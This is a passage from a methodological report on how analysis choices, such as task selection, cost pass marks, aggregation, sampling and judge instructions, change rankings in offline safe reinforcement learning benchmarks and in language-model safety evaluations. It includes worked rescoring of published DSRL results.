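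The analysis used multidimensional unfolding, which draws every universe and every method as a point on a plane, to show which choices affected the rankings. Each universe lies close to the methods that rank highly in it, so universes with similar rankings lie close together. The universes formed two separate clusters, one for each performance measure. The selection of datasets also mattered a lot, aggregation less, and the rule for missing results least.

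Two features of the grid probably exaggerate the instability. First, it combines two performance measures. The concordance index measures only how well a method orders patients by risk, while the Brier score also reflects whether the predicted probabilities are right. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's criteria, these are different quantities, so the grid would be split into two multiverses of 144 universes each. Second, eight of the nine dataset options keep only about half of the datasets, chosen because they are alike in some way. Nießl and colleagues caution that many methods performed almost equally well and that the study's results do not carry over to other benchmarks.

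A similar choice about missing results arises in safe learning. BC-Safe cannot train when no trajectory meets the cost limit. An analyst could then rank it last in that universe, leave it out of the ranking, or drop the universe.

### Dividing the variation among choices

Unfolding shows which choices matter. Functional analysis of variance (fANOVA) adds percentages by splitting the variance of a result into a part for each choice and a part for each interaction between choices.

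Let $f$ be a result such as CDT's rank, and let $V$ be its variance over all universes. For choice $i$, write $c_i$ for the option taken and $b_{-i}$ for the options taken for all the other choices. Then

$$\text{main}_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid c_i]\big)}{V}, \qquad \text{total}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid b_{-i})\big]}{V}.$$

The main effect measures how far the average result shifts from one option to another. The total effect measures how much the result still varies when every other choice stays fixed, so it includes interactions. Here are some invented ranks for CDT:

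| | Limit 20 | Limit 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Low-reward filter | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The four ranks have a variance of 1.5. The average ranks at the two limits are 3 and 1, which have a variance of 1, so the main effect of the limit is 1/1.5, or 67 per cent. The main effect of the filter is 0.25/1.5, or 17 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent is the interaction, because the filter improves CDT's rank at a limit of 20 but does not change it at 40. The total effects are 83 per cent for the limit and 33 per cent for the filter. They add up to more than 100 per cent because both include the interaction.

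Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied fANOVA to a much larger multiverse in *One Model Many Scores*. They trained models on US census data to predict who has public health insurance, and measured how fairly each model treated different racial groups. Their fairness score compares true positive and false positive rates between groups and takes the larger gap, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair. Combining the options for nine design choices, such as which variables to exclude and which type of model to train, produced 61,440 universes.

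The scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1. Two choices and their interaction accounted for 77 per cent of the variance:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How to balance the split between training and test data | 37.5% |
| Interaction of the split with the cutoff | 31.3% |
| Cutoff for turning a predicted probability into a decision | 8.1% |

The interaction was large because one cutoff gave the least fair models when the split balanced the outcome, but the fairest ones on average with any other split. Papers do not normally discuss the choice of cutoff or split at length.

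Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and scored it in 28 ways, for example on residents of one city or without the smallest groups. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the gap between the best and worst score was at least 0.9. This resembles rescoring a trained policy under another cost limit, since the model doesn't change. Tiny groups probably account for part of the spread, because a rate calculated from a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1 by chance, and the smallest racial group made up 0.01 per cent of the data. Simson and colleagues also strongly discourage some of the options they tested, such as leaving groups out of the evaluation, so their grid reflects what someone could do unchallenged more than what is defensible.

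A small sample of universes may be enough to find the most important choices. When Simson and colleagues repeated the fANOVA on random samples of 1 per cent of the universes, the estimated shares had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full grid. The order of the many minor effects was much less reliable in these samples, with a rank correlation of 0.53, which rose to 0.94 when they sampled 20 per cent.

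### Interactions and rare failures

Simson and colleagues used fANOVA software, which fits a random forest, a common prediction model, to the results and then analyses the forest's predictions. Simson and Kern later helped show that this can mislead. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) built a small multiverse with three choices of two options each. Switching either of two choices always changed accuracy by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other's setting. Switching the third always changed it by 4 points. Linear regression, fANOVA and two other forest-based measures all rated the 4-point choice most important. Calculating the total effect directly from the eight results, using the formula above, correctly ranked the two 5-point choices higher.

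In the hurricane data of Simonsohn and colleagues, whether to take the logarithm of storm damage had the third-largest total effect of seven choices, but its main effect was almost zero. A table of average results for each option would therefore make this choice look unimportant.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Rewolinski and colleagues simulated 4,096 universes in which one choice lowered accuracy by 0.30 in 32 of them and had no effect in the others. That choice was the least important of twelve by average variance, but became the most important when they replaced the variance with the range and the average with the maximum. Safe learning needs both calculations because the average alone could easily miss a filter that rarely matters but sometimes makes a policy dangerous.

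Some choices apply only in part of the grid. For instance, the two readings of "half" in DSRL's tempting filter matter only when the filter is on. Rewolinski and colleagues recommend calculating the importance of such a choice only over the universes where it applies, and stating how large that part of the grid is.

For safe learning, an analyst should divide the variance of reward and cost as well as the variance of rank. If CDT's cost is 0.98, a choice that adds 0.03 may account for most of the variation in its rank while barely changing its behavior.

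### Comparing universes with reruns

Rankings would differ between universes even if none of the choices mattered, because each universe has its own training runs. To measure this noise, the analyst can rerun one universe several times with new seeds and compare the resulting rankings using the same measures. Each rerun needs as many seeds as an ordinary universe; otherwise, the noise estimate will be too large or too small.

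Suppose that two reruns of the published universe differ on 2 of 21 pairs on average (a tau of 0.81), while other universes differ from it on 5 (a tau of 0.52). Most of the instability then comes from the dataset choices, but some would have occurred without them. Subtracting 2 from 5 gives only a rough estimate of the choices' effect, because noise can undo a reversal as well as cause one.

Variances are easier to subtract. If the noise is similar everywhere,

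$$V \approx V_{\text{choices}} + s^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance between reruns of one universe. In the example with CDT's ranks, $V$ is 1.5. If reruns had a variance of 0.5, a third of the apparent effect of the choices would be noise. With many choices and only one set of runs per universe, much of that noise would show up as complicated interactions.

Noise can vary between universes, particularly when an algorithm's cost is near the limit in some and far from it in others, so it is better to rerun several universes. Simson and colleagues went further and repeated their whole analysis five times with new seeds, and both the spread of the fairness scores and the importance of each choice stayed very similar. Repeating the whole analysis would take too much compute for most work in reinforcement learning.

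Omi and colleagues made a related comparison using ten algorithms that learn from recorded data without a cost limit. Changing the training settings caused more variation than changing the seed in 92 per cent of algorithm and dataset combinations, or 83 per cent after outlying settings were removed. But among the best quarter of settings, the two caused about the same variation. Whether a choice matters more than the seed therefore depends on how poor its worst options are, which is another reason to leave weak options out of the grid.

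### The benchmark lottery

Rankings also vary with the choice of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues use the term "benchmark lottery" for the idea that a method may seem superior because of factors such as the tasks a field happens to use. They compared about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different results for the top three places.

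They also examined RL Unplugged, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, with seven baselines. The ranking on a single Atari game had an average tau of about 0.49 with the ranking by median score over 46 games, which means that about 5 of the 21 pairs of algorithms reverse. On nine control tasks, the average tau was 0.54. A single task is an extreme selection, but papers sometimes draw conclusions from one.

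Rankings based on more datasets are more reliable, but still not reliable enough to trust. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 57 datasets with continuous actions and counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary scores.

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

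These figures probably understate the problem, because each subset shares results with the full benchmark. Rankings from two benchmarks with no datasets in common would differ more.

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain text as well as numbers, includes an estimate of this disagreement. The researchers repeatedly split the tables into two separate halves of 54 and ranked the same prediction methods on each. The average tau was 0.86, so 7 per cent of pairs were in a different order. Their aim was to estimate how close the benchmark comes to an ideal ranking over all possible tables of this kind. Both halves contain sampling error, whereas the ideal ranking has none, so a benchmark should agree with the ideal better than with another benchmark of the same size:

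$$\mathbb{E}[1-\tau_{N,N}] \approx 2\,\mathbb{E}[1-\tau_{N,\infty}].$$

Here $\tau_{N,N}$ compares two benchmarks of $N$ tables, and $\tau_{N,\infty}$ compares one of them with the ideal ranking. The factor is 2 for very large benchmarks, but the researchers estimate that it is about 1.41 for realistic sizes. For all 108 tables, they estimate a tau of 0.93 with the ideal ranking, which would put 3.5 per cent of pairs in the wrong order.

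DSRL has about a third as many tasks, and many of them are similar, so its ranking is probably further from any ideal ranking. The 0.93 figure cannot be applied to DSRL directly, because tau depends on which methods are compared.

The benchmark also includes a test of whether one type of task really favours different methods. For each field, such as education or food, the researchers compared the ranking on its tables with the full ranking. They did the same for 200 random sets with the same number of tables. Only food, with six tables and a tau of 0.27, fell below the range expected from chance. An analyst could test DSRL's Velocity tasks against random sets of the same size before concluding that the tasks need a separate ranking.

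With this method, Omi and colleagues found that the source of the data affects the ranking. They grouped their datasets by whether the trajectories came from a human, a trained policy, a script or another source. The average tau between rankings from different sources was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. Since even random groups agreed weakly, noise from small groups explains much of the disagreement between sources, but apparently not all of it. DSRL also mixes data from trained experts and rule-based drivers.

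In *STRABLE*, four changes to data preparation, including a different treatment of missing values, gave rankings with taus between 0.7 and 0.96 against the original. At a tau of 0.7, 15 per cent of pairs reverse, about twice the share that reverse between two separate halves of the benchmark. *STRABLE* nevertheless describes the rankings as "highly preserved".

Better task selection can reduce how much a ranking depends on chance. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Spearman correlation between rankings on a random selection of tasks and rankings on the full benchmark can fall to 0.54. With a selection of "mid-range" tasks, it never fell below 0.87.

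### Permutation tests

Simonsohn and colleagues propose a significance test for a whole specification curve. For the hurricanes, they shuffle only the names among the storms, so any link between names and deaths in the shuffled data is due to chance. They run all 1,728 analyses on the shuffled data, repeat this many times, and check how often chance produces a curve as extreme as the real one. The test is valid even if some of the individual analyses rest on false assumptions, but it assumes that any storm could have received any name.

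In a benchmark, the analyst can swap the names of two algorithms instead. If CDT and BC-Safe were interchangeable, swapping their results on any task would make no systematic difference. Each swap has to apply to all universes at once, because the universes share tasks and data. Their results are therefore not independent, and a CDT lead in 300 of 432 universes can't be treated like 300 heads in 432 coin tosses.

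Suppose that CDT's lead over BC-Safe, averaged over all universes, is 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 and −0.02 on four tasks. Swapping or keeping the two algorithms' names on each task gives 16 combinations. Four of them produce an average at least as far from zero as the original average, so the p-value is 4/16, or 0.25. Even if CDT led on all four tasks, the p-value could not be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. With eight tasks, the minimum is 2/256, or 0.008. This example compares reward alone, which only makes sense if both algorithms are safe. Otherwise, the analyst could use the share of universes in which CDT ranks higher.

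A low p-value is evidence that the two algorithms differ, but it doesn't mean that their order is stable. The difference between CDT and BC-Safe could be significant even if CDT ranked below BC-Safe in 30 per cent of universes. The test's null hypothesis is also hardly ever true, since it assumes that two different algorithms are exactly interchangeable, and with enough tasks even a trivial difference becomes significant. A high p-value may mean only that there were too few tasks.

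DSRL's Button tasks resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Swapping the names for a whole family of tasks at once is more cautious, and DSRL's eight families would still allow 256 combinations. For a question about rank reversals, though, the reversal rate is a more direct answer than any p-value.

### Whether anyone has run a full safe learning multiverse

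No published multiverse analysis of safe learning rankings appears to combine several choices about the data and the cost limit, retrain several algorithms in each universe, and report how their order changes. Three searches of arXiv, the main repository for machine learning preprints, found none as of early December 2026. One could still exist under another name, such as "sensitivity analysis", or in the appendix of a paper about a new algorithm. Companies may also have run one without publishing it.

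The closest studies each cover only part of this question. Haroon and Fleming compared many ways of selecting trajectories on 15 DSRL tasks, but mostly with behaviour cloning. Omi and colleagues retrained ten algorithms on a very large scale, but without a safety constraint. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports almost no agreement in how four safety benchmarks rank 12 models. But those benchmarks test different kinds of behaviour, so they are not alternative versions of one study.

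The computing required does not fully explain the gap. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU hours for more than 160,000 policies, while the grid of 18 DSRL datasets planned earlier would need about 35,000 training runs, most of them on ordinary processors.

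## A worked example with published scores

Part of a multiverse analysis of DSRL needs no training runs, because anyone can rescore the published results. The rankings below are a new calculation from the score tables of Liu and colleagues, who did not publish these rankings themselves. The calculation covers their SafetyGymnasium tasks and varies three scoring choices with two options each, which gives eight universes:

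- the list of tasks (the 15 in the main text of the 2023 preprint, or all 21 in its appendix);
- the summary of normalised cost across tasks (mean or median);
- the pass mark for that summary (1.0, or 1.1 as an illustrative tolerance).

In each universe, the winner is the algorithm with the highest mean reward among those at or below the pass mark.

Liu and colleagues call the 15 tasks in the preprint "representative", but do not explain in the main text how they chose them. They left out all four Circle tasks, Hopper and Ant. The journal version, published in July 2024, drops the 15-task table and adds standard deviations. Its average scores for the 21 tasks match the preprint's, so the calculation is the same with either version.

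The 10 per cent tolerance represents a reader who would overlook a small excess. It is not a convention in the field. Recent papers, such as those by Keswani and colleagues and by Haroon and Fleming, still require the average cost to be at or below the limit.

### One universe step by step

Take the universe with 15 tasks, the mean and a pass mark of 1.1. CDT's mean normalised cost is

$$\frac{1.60+1.58+1.21+1.25+0.40+1.30+1.68+1.57+1.12+1.34+0.48+0.65+0.01+0.96+0.06}{15} = \frac{15.21}{15} \approx 1.01.$$

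The terms cover, in order, two tasks each for CarButton, CarGoal, CarPush, PointButton, PointGoal and PointPush, then one each for HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d. The same sum for BC-Safe gives 8.87/15, or 0.59. (The preprint has 0.60, probably because it averaged unrounded scores.) The other five algorithms have mean costs between 1.54 and 3.15, so only CDT and BC-Safe pass. CDT wins with a mean reward of 7.14/15, or 0.48, compared with 3.99/15, or 0.27, for BC-Safe.

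The other universes use the same kind of arithmetic on these figures:

| Algorithm | Mean reward, 15 tasks | Mean cost, 15 tasks | Median cost, 15 tasks | Mean reward, 21 tasks | Mean cost, 21 tasks | Median cost, 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.34 | 2.30 | 1.05 | 0.46 | 3.03 | 1.97 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| CDT | 0.48 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
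| BCQ-Lag | 0.41 | 2.88 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 3.29 | 2.13 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.40 | 2.06 | 1.60 | 0.39 | 2.70 | 2.33 |
| CPQ | 0.36 | 3.15 | 1.42 | 0.27 | 2.79 | 2.11 |
| COptiDICE | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 2.65 | 1.51 |

The eight universes have three different winners:

| Tasks | Cost summary | Pass mark | Algorithms that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Mean | 1.0 | BC-Safe | BC-Safe |
| 15 | Mean | 1.1 | BC-Safe, CDT | CDT |
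| 15 | Median | 1.0 | BC-Safe | BC-Safe |
| 15 | Median | 1.1 | BC-Safe, BC-All | BC-All |
| 21 | Mean | 1.0 | BC-Safe | BC-Safe |
| 21 | Mean | 1.1 | BC-Safe, CDT | CDT |
| 21 | Median | 1.0 | BC-Safe | BC-Safe |
| 21 | Median | 1.1 | BC-Safe | BC-Safe |

BC-Safe wins five universes, and in all five it is the only algorithm that passes. When another algorithm also passes, BC-Safe has the lower reward.

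BC-All's win is the strangest result, because BC-All has no safety mechanism. If the usual rule also ranks the algorithms that fail, BC-All places between first and sixth of seven.

### Moving the pass mark

The result of five wins in eight depends on the tolerance. CDT has the highest mean reward on both task lists, so it wins whenever the tolerance is large enough for its cost to pass.

| Tasks and cost summary | Winner as the pass mark rises from 1.0 |
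|---|---|
| 15 tasks, mean | BC-Safe, then CDT from 1.01 |
| 15 tasks, median | BC-Safe, then BC-All from 1.05 and CDT from 1.21 |
| 21 tasks, mean | BC-Safe, then CDT from 1.06 |
| 21 tasks, median | BC-Safe, then CDT from 1.12 |

With a tolerance of 2 per cent instead of 10, BC-Safe would win seven of the eight universes. At 25 per cent, BC-Safe and CDT would win four each. An analyst can therefore change the split considerably by choosing a different tolerance, so the tolerances at which the winner changes are more informative than the number of wins.

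Noise could justify either the tolerance or a stricter pass mark. CDT's excess of 1 or 6 per cent could be due to chance, but noise can also make an unsafe algorithm look safe, so a cautious analyst could just as well lower the pass mark to 0.9. BC-Safe would then win with both task lists and both summaries.

### What the mean and the median leave out

For an odd number of tasks, the median cost is at or below the pass mark exactly when more than half of the tasks' costs are. BC-All passes with the median on the 15-task list because its cost is at or below 1.1 on eight tasks. The median is a poor summary of harm because the result doesn't depend on how far the other seven costs exceed 1.1. BC-All's normalised cost on HalfCheetah is 13.1, and BC-All would still pass if that cost were a hundred times higher.

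The mean cost includes the tasks where an algorithm is unsafe, but it lets low costs on other tasks offset the violations. CDT's mean cost over the 21 tasks is 1.06, with an average of 0.47 on the nine tasks where it is safe and 1.50 on the twelve where it is not. Allowing the mean to exceed the limit by 6 per cent would therefore accept an algorithm that exceeds it by about 50 per cent, on average, on most of the tasks. CDT's near-zero cost on HalfCheetah, for example, lowers the mean but does not help someone who operates the CarButton robot.

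Counting safe tasks avoids this offsetting and separates BC-Safe from CDT more clearly. BC-Safe is within the limit on 17 of the 21 tasks and CDT on 9, while the other five algorithms are each within it on 4 to 7. Raising the limit to 1.1 increases the counts for BC-Safe and CDT only to 19 and 10. Seo and colleagues report both a count of safe tasks and group averages for DexDICE.

Counting the tasks an algorithm passes ignores reward. One way to include reward is to give the algorithm its normalised reward on each task it passes and zero on every other task, then average over all tasks. Zero on the normalised scale is the lowest recorded reward, so this treats an unsafe policy as useless.

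| Tasks | Pass mark | BC-Safe | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.0 | 0.221 | 0.213 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.266 | 0.213 |
| 21 | 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.257 |
| 21 | 1.1 | 0.296 | 0.288 |

BC-Safe leads in every row, but in three of them by less than 0.01, and a result this close is better reported as a tie. CDT earns much more reward where it is safe, but BC-Safe is safe more often.

Under the usual rule, BC-Safe ranks higher than CDT on 12 of the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks, including all the Goal and Button tasks. CDT ranks higher on 8, including three of the four Push tasks, and the two tie on Ant. Liu and colleagues write that CDT outperforms BC-Safe "in most tasks". This is narrowly true over all 38 tasks, where CDT leads on 20 and BC-Safe on 17, but false on SafetyGymnasium.

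### Pruning the eight universes

Following Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice, an analyst would remove some of the options because they are worse than their alternatives. The analyst can drop the median because it ignores the size of violations. The analyst can also drop the 15-task list, because scores exist for all 21 tasks and nobody has given a reason to prefer the shorter list.

The two remaining universes both use 21 tasks and the mean. BC-Safe wins with a cost limit of 1.0 and CDT wins with a limit of 1.1, so the result depends on whether a mean cost of 1.06 is acceptable. The case for the looser limit is weak, given what that mean hides. BC-Safe is the better choice for someone who needs a single algorithm to be safe on as many of these tasks as possible. The overall winner hardly matters to someone who can choose a different algorithm for each task.

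### Averages that depend on one task

On the nine MetaDrive driving tasks, BC-Safe has a mean normalised cost of 0.58. The preprint's main text includes only three of these tasks, and on those its mean cost is

$$\frac{0.14 + 0.21 + 3.25}{3} = 1.20.$$

BC-Safe thus appears unsafe on the short list and comfortably safe on the full one. The cost of 3.25 comes from "hardsparse", a difficult road with light traffic, and makes up 90 per cent of the total cost on the short list and 63 per cent on the full list. BC-Safe's mean cost over the other eight tasks is 0.24. The median hardly changes between the lists, from 0.21 on three tasks to 0.22 on nine.

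Dropping this task just because it is an outlier would be wrong, because an algorithm that usually imitates safe driving but fails badly on one kind of road has a real problem. The preprint's appendix says BC-Safe keeps its cost below 1 "across all tasks", but the table beside that statement shows seven exceptions among the 38 tasks. The journal version more accurately says that BC-Safe satisfies most of the safety requirements.

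CDT's average on SafetyGymnasium is similarly sensitive to the choice of tasks. Removing CarCircle2, where CDT has its highest cost of the 21 tasks (2.53), lowers its mean cost from 1.06 to 0.98, and CDT then wins at the strict pass mark. On the 15-task list, removing any one of eight tasks also makes CDT win. Of the 54,264 ways to choose 15 tasks from the 21, about a quarter would give CDT a mean cost of 1.0 or below, by a normal approximation. CDT would win on all of those lists, because no other algorithm with as much reward could pass.

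Later papers have selected different tasks. *GAS* (2026), which presents a method based on generative models, uses all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks but only four from SafetyGymnasium, the Circle tasks that the preprint's 15-task list omits. None of the seven DSRL baselines passes on these four tasks by mean or median cost, even with a threshold of 1.1. The closest by mean cost are BC-Safe at 1.48 and CDT at 1.50. Like the preprint, Haroon and Fleming use 15 SafetyGymnasium tasks, but they include Circle tasks and leave out the Push tasks.

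### The same choices in the other two simulators

The preprint has a short and a full task list for each simulator, so the same eight universes can be computed for BulletSafetyGym (five or eight tasks) and MetaDrive (three or nine tasks).

| Simulator | BC-Safe wins | CDT wins | BCQ-Lag wins | BC-All wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
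| MetaDrive | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

On BulletSafetyGym, using the median helps CDT instead of harming it. CDT's mean cost is slightly over the limit on both task lists, but its median cost is 0.95 on the five-task list and about 0.97 on the eight-task list, so CDT wins with the median even at the strict pass mark. Switching from the mean to the median doesn't consistently help or harm an algorithm, so a rule of thumb about which is more lenient would be unreliable.

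BCQ-Lag wins twice on MetaDrive, but only when a short task list is combined with a tolerance. Its mean cost is 1.01 on the three tasks in the short list and 2.05 on all nine, which is clearly unsafe. BC-All is also clearly unsafe on the full list and wins only under the same combination.

The choice of simulators also matters. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method, MoViL, on BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, which both satisfy an assumption the method needs. That is a legitimate reason to leave out SafetyGymnasium. But CDT wins 12 of the 16 universes on the two included simulators and only 2 of 8 on the omitted one, so a ranking from one group does not necessarily hold for the other.

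### A newer method against the old scores

A tolerance can also change which method wins in comparisons with newer methods. Brahmanage and Kumar compare their method, BCRL, with four others, including CDT. Their CDT scores match those in DSRL. BCRL tracks how much cost is still allowed and restricts the policy to actions whose lowest expected future cost fits within that amount. Each cell in the table below gives the mean reward, with the mean normalised cost in brackets.

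| Simulator | BCRL | CDT | Winner at 1.0 | Winner at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.38 (0.57) | 0.54 (1.06) | BCRL | CDT |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.58 (0.67) | 0.68 (1.04) | BCRL | CDT |
| MetaDrive | 0.69 (0.81) | 0.42 (0.80) | BCRL | BCRL |

The winners are chosen from all five methods in Brahmanage and Kumar's comparison. They say BCRL has the highest average performance on all three simulators, but this is true only with the strict pass mark. The number of safe tasks is much more robust evidence for their method than the averages are, because BCRL is within the limit on all 38 tasks and CDT on 21.

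### Missing seeds and unchanged training data

The published scores are averages over seeds as well as over the three cost limits, so this calculation cannot show whether another set of training runs would give the same winners. The standard deviations in the journal version do not isolate the variation between seeds either. According to the table's caption, each covers 180 test episodes, 20 for each combination of three seeds and three cost limits.

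That description does not fit all the numbers. BC-All ignores the limit, so its average cost $C$ should be about the same at limits of 20, 40 and 80. Its normalised costs would then be $C/20$, $C/40$ and $C/80$, and the standard deviation of these three values alone is 53 per cent of their mean. BC-All's published normalised cost on PointGoal1 is 0.95 ± 0.07, a spread of only 7 per cent. The published figure may describe the variation between seeds after averaging over the limits, but the caption does not confirm this.

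The ambiguity can carry over to other papers. On PointButton1, Brahmanage and Kumar list CDT's normalised cost as 1.68 ± 0.13, exactly as in DSRL, while the ± values for the other four methods in that row range from 1.03 to 3.20. A reader could easily conclude that CDT is far more consistent, but the ± values may measure different things.

Rescoring also keeps the tuning fixed. Liu and colleagues tuned the algorithms with tests in the simulator and set the safety-related parameters, such as penalty coefficients, at a cost limit of 40. That is the middle of the three limits for SafetyGymnasium but the loosest for the other two simulators. Tuning at 20 might have improved some algorithms more than others, and only new training runs could show by how much. Measuring the effect of any filter or data mixture would also require new training runs, since all eight universes use policies trained on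 the same data.

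## Replication evidence from safety tests of language models

Safety tests of language models are easier to vary than DSRL. Their datasets contain questions for existing models, so researchers can change the questions or the scoring without training anything.

A typical test sends a model several hundred prompts that ask for harmful help and collects one or more answers to each. A judge, usually a second language model with written instructions, labels each answer harmful or harmless. The share of harmful answers is the model's score, and the model with the lowest share ranks first. Some tests also set a cutoff above which a model fails. Other tests replace the prompts with scenarios in which the model acts as an agent, for example by running commands on a computer, and the judge checks the record for misconduct.

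| Part of a safety test | Counterpart in safe reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Prompts or scenarios | Tasks and their starting states |
| Sampling: how many answers per prompt, and how random | Test episodes for each policy |
| Judge | The simulator's cost function |
| Cutoff for the share of harmful answers | Cost limit |
| Aggregate over prompts and harm categories | Average over tasks |
| Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Reward |

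Builders filter and label both the prompts and DSRL's trajectories, but the trajectories train the policies, whereas the prompts are used only to test finished models. Removing half of the prompts can therefore change a model's score but not its behaviour, unless a developer has trained on them. The judge is also less reliable than a simulator, which counts collisions by a fixed rule. The judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

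Most of the published evidence concerns scores. A choice can move every model's score by 20 points without changing the order of any two.

### Which prompts to include

Common sets of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use just part of a set. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts and complain that many papers barely explain the selection. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

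$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If half of the answers are harmful, the margin is about 15 percentage points with 40 prompts, 8 with 150 and 5 with 400.

This formula assumes a random sample of prompts, but builders may select them for a purpose. The pipeline in *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which builds tests with images, favours items that separate models, elicit obviously harmful responses and cover diverse scenarios. Such a filter makes a test more sensitive, but it also changes the scale of the scores. Suppose two models refuse the same 900 of 1,000 prompts. Of the other 100, model A answers 20 harmfully and model B answers 30. Their scores are 2 and 3 per cent on the full set, but 20 and 30 per cent if the filter keeps only those 100. The order is the same, but both models pass a 5 per cent cutoff before filtering and fail it afterwards. A filter could also change the order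 if the builder selected prompts on which one particular model had failed.

Some prompts on these lists are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Of the ten prompts in the category for political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A prompt in another category asked about the subscription model of adult websites. A model that answers such questions gets a worse safety score for being helpful. Dropping them is therefore defensible, and it would most help the models that answer most readily. Chouldechova and colleagues did not re-rank the models without these prompts, so their evidence concerns the scores and not whether the ranking would change.

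### How many answers to collect

Some tests collect one answer per prompt, and others count a prompt as failed if any of many answers is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one test procedure had a success rate of 0.89 and another 0.31. The first took the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each prompt, while the second took a single answer. If one answer is harmful with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $K$ independent answers is harmful is

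$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 0.98.

They then collected repeated answers from two Llama 2 models to 100 prompts under 49 settings, which varied how randomly the model chose its words. The share of individual answers that were harmful stayed near 0.2, except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with randomness. A researcher could therefore conclude that these settings hardly matter or that they matter a lot, depending on which measure they used.

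The number of answers can also reverse a ranking, as two invented models show:

| Model | Harmful share, one answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A: always harmful on 20% of prompts, never on the rest | 20% | 20% |
| B: harmful 5% of the time on every prompt | 5% | 92% |

B ranks first in the one-answer column, which describes a user who asks once, and second in the fifty-answer column, which describes a user who keeps asking. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's criteria, the two columns measure different quantities and belong in separate multiverses.

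### Who judges, and with what instructions

The best evidence on rankings concerns the judge, because researchers can store answers and relabel them. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of the 400 prompts in HarmBench, a widely used set. One judge model then labelled the answers under 12 versions of its instructions. The versions all defined harm the same way but differed in phrasing, in whether the judge had to assess each claim separately, and in whether it had to act as an expert.

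DeepSeek V3's share of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, and the share varied by more than 13 points for four of the six models. Rephrasing alone changed one score by 20.1 points.

The order of the models was much more stable. In the published rates, MiniMax M2 has the lowest share under all 12 versions, with one tie, and DeepSeek V3 always has the highest. Only two of the 15 pairs of models reverse: Claude Sonnet 4-6 and GLM-5 under two versions, and Claude Sonnet 4-6 and Kimi K2.5 under one. The order changed little because stricter wording raised most of the scores together.

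Zhang nevertheless calls the rankings "moderately unstable", partly because of a bootstrap over the 400 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, for instance, changed order in 55.8 per cent of the resamples. But a resample counted as a change if the pair's order differed between any two of the 12 versions, so this percentage tends to grow with the number of versions. In the published rates, the two models tie once and never reverse order.

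The wording of the instructions matters more when a test has a cutoff. With an illustrative cutoff of 10 per cent, five of the six models pass under two versions of the instructions, but only two models pass under six other versions.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models understand and respond to risks in robotics, shows the opposite pattern. It kept five models' answers and the scoring criteria fixed and replaced the GPT-5 judge with two others. No score changed by more than 1.5 points. Yet on the Snapshot track, switching to the Gemini judge moved the model EmbodiSafety-4B from second place to fourth, because three models were within 1.9 points of each other.

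| Comparison | Largest change in a score | Pairs that ever reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 12 versions of the instructions | 24.2 points | 2 of 15 |
| *EmbodiSafety*, Snapshot track, three judges | 1.5 points | 2 of 10 |
| *EmbodiSafety*, Trajectory track, three judges | 1.5 points | 0 of 10 |

The size of the change in scores is therefore a poor guide to whether the models' ranking is stable. Stability depends on how much the changes differ from model to model, relative to the gaps between the models' scores.

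Zhang also ran an experiment with three judge models, and the average Kendall's tau between rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.74. However, each judge model received different versions of the instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording.

Uneven errors are the main danger. Let $\alpha$ be a model's true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected score is

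$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

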